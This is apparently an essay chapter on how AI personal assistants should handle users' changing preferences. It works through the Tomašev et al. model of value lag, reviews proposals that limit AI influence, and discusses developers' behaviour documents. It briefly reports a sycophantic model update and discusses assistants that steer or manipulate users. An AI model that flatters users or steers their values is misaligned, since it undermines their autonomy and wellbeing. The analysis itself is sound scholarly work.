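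Some records are instructions for the future, such as Alice's request that her assistant refuse when she later asks for unhealthy food. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the earlier one as it comes within reach, even if they have learned nothing in between. Alice may have foreseen this. Her order for fast food is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about the instruction, because she meant the instruction for that moment.

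But if she could never cancel it, the assistant would be locking her into her earlier choice, even though she had asked it to. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel with a day's delay. If she still wants to cancel the next morning, the reason is probably not just last night's appetite. Until then, the assistant can decline to place the order without stopping her from placing it herself.

The assistant should not invent commitments for a person. Nadia's years of cycling were not an instruction to refuse her a car, and neither was a remark that she would never own one. But if she had asked the assistant, on the day she accepted the car, not to renew the lease until she had spent a month back on a bicycle, it should remind her and arrange the month, because she would already have accepted the loss of 0.5.

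Throughout, the assistant should not steer her towards either answer, but if it knows of a safe cycle route or a cheaper lease, it should tell her. A useful check is whether it would give her the same facts, at the same time and with the same emphasis, if she were leaning the other way.

### How quickly an assistant should update

It might seem simpler to have the assistant learn continuously, so that its picture of Nadia is never far out of date. How well this works depends on how much the assistant influences her. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of the two effects together at Google DeepMind. Each simulated person has a set of values, V, and a personal assistant with an estimate of them, M. A third set, E, represents the values that would suit present conditions best. At each step, the assistant moves its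 estimate part of the way towards the person's current values:

next M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

The person's values change too:

next V = V + random exploration + s × (neighbours' average − V) + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

The learning rate, λ, is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of a person, w is how quickly people adapt to conditions through their own experience, and s is the strength of social influence. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equation it measures AI influence, or how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate of them. Because that estimate is an average of the past, the assistant always pulls the person towards who they used to be. Nadia's assistant would do this if it kept suggesting cycling holidays and reminding her how much she loved her bicycle.

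Suppose conditions drift steadily, so that E moves by v at every step, and ignore social influence and random exploration. Eventually V and M also move by v at every step, each a fixed distance behind. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant's estimate is v/λ behind the person. For V to keep up,

w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v

Putting v/λ in place of V − M gives

E − V = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

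Without AI influence, the person would lag conditions by v/w, so the assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence doesn't change the population's average path when everyone faces the same conditions and influence between people is mutual, so leaving it out matters less than it may seem.

Their default values are 0.1 for α and λ, and 0.05 for w. The table also shows what happens if the assistant learns five times more slowly.

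| AI influence (α) | Learning rate (λ) | Lag multiplied by | Steps behind conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 6 | 120 |

A step has no fixed length in the model. If a step were a week, people would be about five months behind without an assistant, nine months behind with the default one and more than two years behind with the slow learner.

As AI influence grows, users fall further behind conditions, but they might not notice. The distance between a person and their assistant's estimate, v/λ, does not depend on α, so the assistant seems to understand them just as well as before. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, so they keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A developer who measured only how well the assistant matched its users would miss the problem too.

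Sudden changes produce a similar result. In one set of simulations, the researchers changed conditions abruptly and counted the steps until people's average wellbeing, as the model defines it, returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In another set, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly from an extreme shock, while one with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants.

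Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but they also prove that the effects of a single shock eventually die away in their basic model. With the default values for λ and w, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps when α is 0.1 and every 89 steps when α is 0.5. The simulation ran for only 120 steps after the shock. Lock-in in this model is therefore a long delay, which may still be serious for someone living through it.

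Raising λ makes the assistant learn faster, but the model overstates the benefit because the simulated assistant observes V exactly. A real assistant sees only choices and answers, which people sometimes reverse for no lasting reason. If λ is 0.5, the latest observation makes up half of the estimate, so if Nadia drives once because of a puncture, the assistant could conclude that she prefers driving. If λ is 0.1, one odd day hardly matters, but after a real and complete change in her preference, the assistant needs seven observations to get halfway to the new one.

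It is better to start by reducing α. When α is zero, a slow assistant no longer holds the person back, although it can still book the wrong thing. Nadia's assistant could be slow to conclude that she has become a driver if it stopped basing its suggestions on her being a cyclist.

Tomašev and colleagues also test an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when a person's values are far from E. Reducing influence alone worked less well, because the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values and pulled the person back toward them once its influence returned. But this assistant has to know the distance between V and E, and the researchers acknowledge that no real assistant can measure it. A run of choices that the assistant failed to predict might be a rough sign that the distance is large. The assistant could also use different rates for different decisions, updating Nadia's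 playlist after a few songs but requiring months of evidence before committing her to a lease.

### Lock-in across a population

The delay can spread beyond the people who use an assistant. In an extended version of the model, conditions partly follow what the population wants, as when a city plans its roads around how residents prefer to travel. If outside forces alone would move conditions at a speed v₀, the eventual speed is

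v₀ / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

where κ is how strongly institutions respond to people's values. If κ equals w, conditions change at half of v₀ without AI influence, a third with the default assistant and a seventh with the slow learner. People's attachment to the past slows their institutions down, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation.

Assistants can also control what people learn about the world. Suppose half of what Nadia learns about present conditions comes through an assistant that filters it to fit her old values. By the same derivation, with the default numbers, she would be 90 steps behind instead of 40. So her assistant should not choose her local news based on what she liked last year.

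In a simulated society of groups whose conditions differ, very strong social influence pulls everyone to the same average values, which may suit nobody. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this would harm culturally diverse communities. But they derive the result for conditions that don't change, where each assistant eventually catches up with its user and the α term disappears, so people would converge in this way even without assistants.

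All these results also depend on how α enters the equation. Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards their past, so a stronger pull creates a longer lag, as expected. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant. The model leaves out an assistant that pushes people towards new preferences because those preferences are easier to satisfy, as Carroll and colleagues feared. Modelling such an assistant would require a pull towards something other than M.

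### Whether there is anything to catch up with

The model's most questionable assumption is that there is always a best set of values, E. In the model, a person's wellbeing falls as their values move away from E, so any delay in reaching E counts as a loss. The assumption is plausible for some changes, such as learning to value digital skills as paper forms disappear, but much less plausible when conditions get worse.

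After the city cancelled the cycle path, for example, a driver's values probably fitted Nadia's conditions best. In the model, her continued wish to cycle would be a failure to adapt. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker who accepted lower pay than the men, would be well adapted. If she began to resent the lower pay, her wellbeing in the model would fall. The model's ideal is therefore close to the adaptive preferences that worried Elster and Nussbaum.

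Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values may sometimes protect people. Resistance to a bad change can also help to reverse it when conditions respond to what people want. For example, the city might reconsider because some people still ask for the path.

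The factor 1 + α/λ is still useful without the assumption, because it measures how much longer an old preference lasts under an assistant's influence, whether or not it should. The assistant needs something besides the speed of adaptation to decide which changes to resist.

### Giving the assistant a different target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should aim to follow the norms of its role, as a good human assistant does, rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. It would treat those preferences as information it needs for the job. In their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants. It gives more weight to the person's underlying values than to a passing request, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending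 to know which is better.

On this view, the assistant doesn't have to put Nadia the cyclist and Nadia the driver on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are wary of dividing a person into successive selves and weighting them, as Pettigrew does, partly because this ignores the practical unity of a single life. Their assistant would set out the lease options and leave the choice to her. This leaves open what it should do if she never replies and the lease renews automatically. The norms also allow only acceptable kinds of value change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide collectively which kinds those are. They accept ordinary reward functions for narrow jobs such as planning a trip, so a tool that only compares lease prices may need none of this.

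Kanwal and Tran keep a person's wellbeing as the goal but restrict how the system may change the person on the way there. They propose five restrictions:

- The system should not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- At the end, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
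- The system's influence on preferences should stay within a limit, compared with a baseline such as a human tutor or minimal intervention.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that people's preferences depend on.
- The less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The last restriction supports the one-month extension. The rule about endorsement at the end would be weak by itself, because Bob was pleased to have become a conspiracy theorist. But the limits on influence and factual error might have protected him.

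However, the limit on influence needs more work. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and they cap this distance at every step. The cap limits only how far apart the two can be, although they say it limits the speed of change. With a cap of 0.2, the assistant could move Nadia's preference by 0.2 overnight. And because the formula compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to push her towards cars or bicycles could count as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues avoid this second problem by comparing the probabilities of whole paths.

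Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave it to others to set the limits, choose the baseline and decide how to measure preferences. They suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which seems sensible. An assistant that plans all of Nadia's journeys should have to meet a higher standard than a website she uses once to compare leases.

A different approach is to record why people want things. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of options mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and that written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague to guide a system reliably in new situations. They instead propose "thick models of value", which put some structure on what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold.

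In one version, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and not merely as a means to something else. Nadia might say she looks for a journey that clears her head, or one that gives her time with her colleagues. The assistant could then look for a commute that does both, which it would not find by comparing her scores for "car" and "bicycle".

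This approach also helps distinguish an improvement in someone's values from drift. A new value may be better than an old one if it corrects an error or fills a gap, or if it explains how to balance two values that conflict. For example, respect for other people can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. If Nadia used to judge her commute only by the exercise and now also considers how much of the evening she has left with her daughter, her new outlook includes something the old one missed. If she has only stopped noticing the fresh air, the change looks more like drift because it adds nothing to her outlook.

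But the experiments on choice blindness showed that people are good at producing reasons after the fact, and an assistant could record those reasons as values. Some of Nadia's preference may also be plain taste, with no deeper value behind it, and she may reasonably want the assistant to serve that too. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Matija Franklin co-wrote this paper, the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and the paper on the DeepMind model, so the three are not independent evidence against relying on fixed preferences.

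### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives even when it disagrees, though it may voice concern. It also wants Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without becoming paternalistic.

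Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it against their interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

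Askell and Carlsmith also rule out manipulation, including persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses, and deception through selective emphasis. They want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is really ambiguous, but they consider it a fault to ask more often than necessary in simple tasks. They tell it to consider how reversible a possible harm is. This fits the advice to wait on the lease, ask one neutral question and look for a break clause.

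The test doesn't settle Nadia's case, though. Reflecting as a cyclist, she might not endorse relying on an assistant that had made driving so easy, but as a driver she might be grateful for it. Anyone applying the test has to choose one of these perspectives or use a rule for combining them, such as requiring both to agree.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first draft, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* reports. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, puts more emphasis on helping users make their own best decisions. Models should avoid "steering users with an agenda", but also try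 to understand a user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate.

That seems a better rule for Nadia's assistant than never trying to change her mind. If she wrongly believes that every cycle route is dangerous, the assistant should correct her, even though that may well change her mind. But critical feedback and steering can look the same to an observer, and the difference may depend on whether the developer rewards the assistant for one answer more than the other.

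Published rules are also not evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o two months after publishing the February 2025 version of its rules, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. A buyer choosing an assistant for people like Nadia should also ask for measurements, such as whether users who see the assistant's suggestions end up with different preferences from similar users who don't.

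Even a rule that models follow perfectly could have side effects when millions of people use those models. Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of developer values to their model, and these values pull every assistant's estimate towards the same point. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other, their conditions suit values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the pull is as strong as the default learning rate, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them. Askell and Carlsmith have a similar worry. Because Claude talks to so many people, they want it to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves, so that it doesn't make everyone's opinions more alike.
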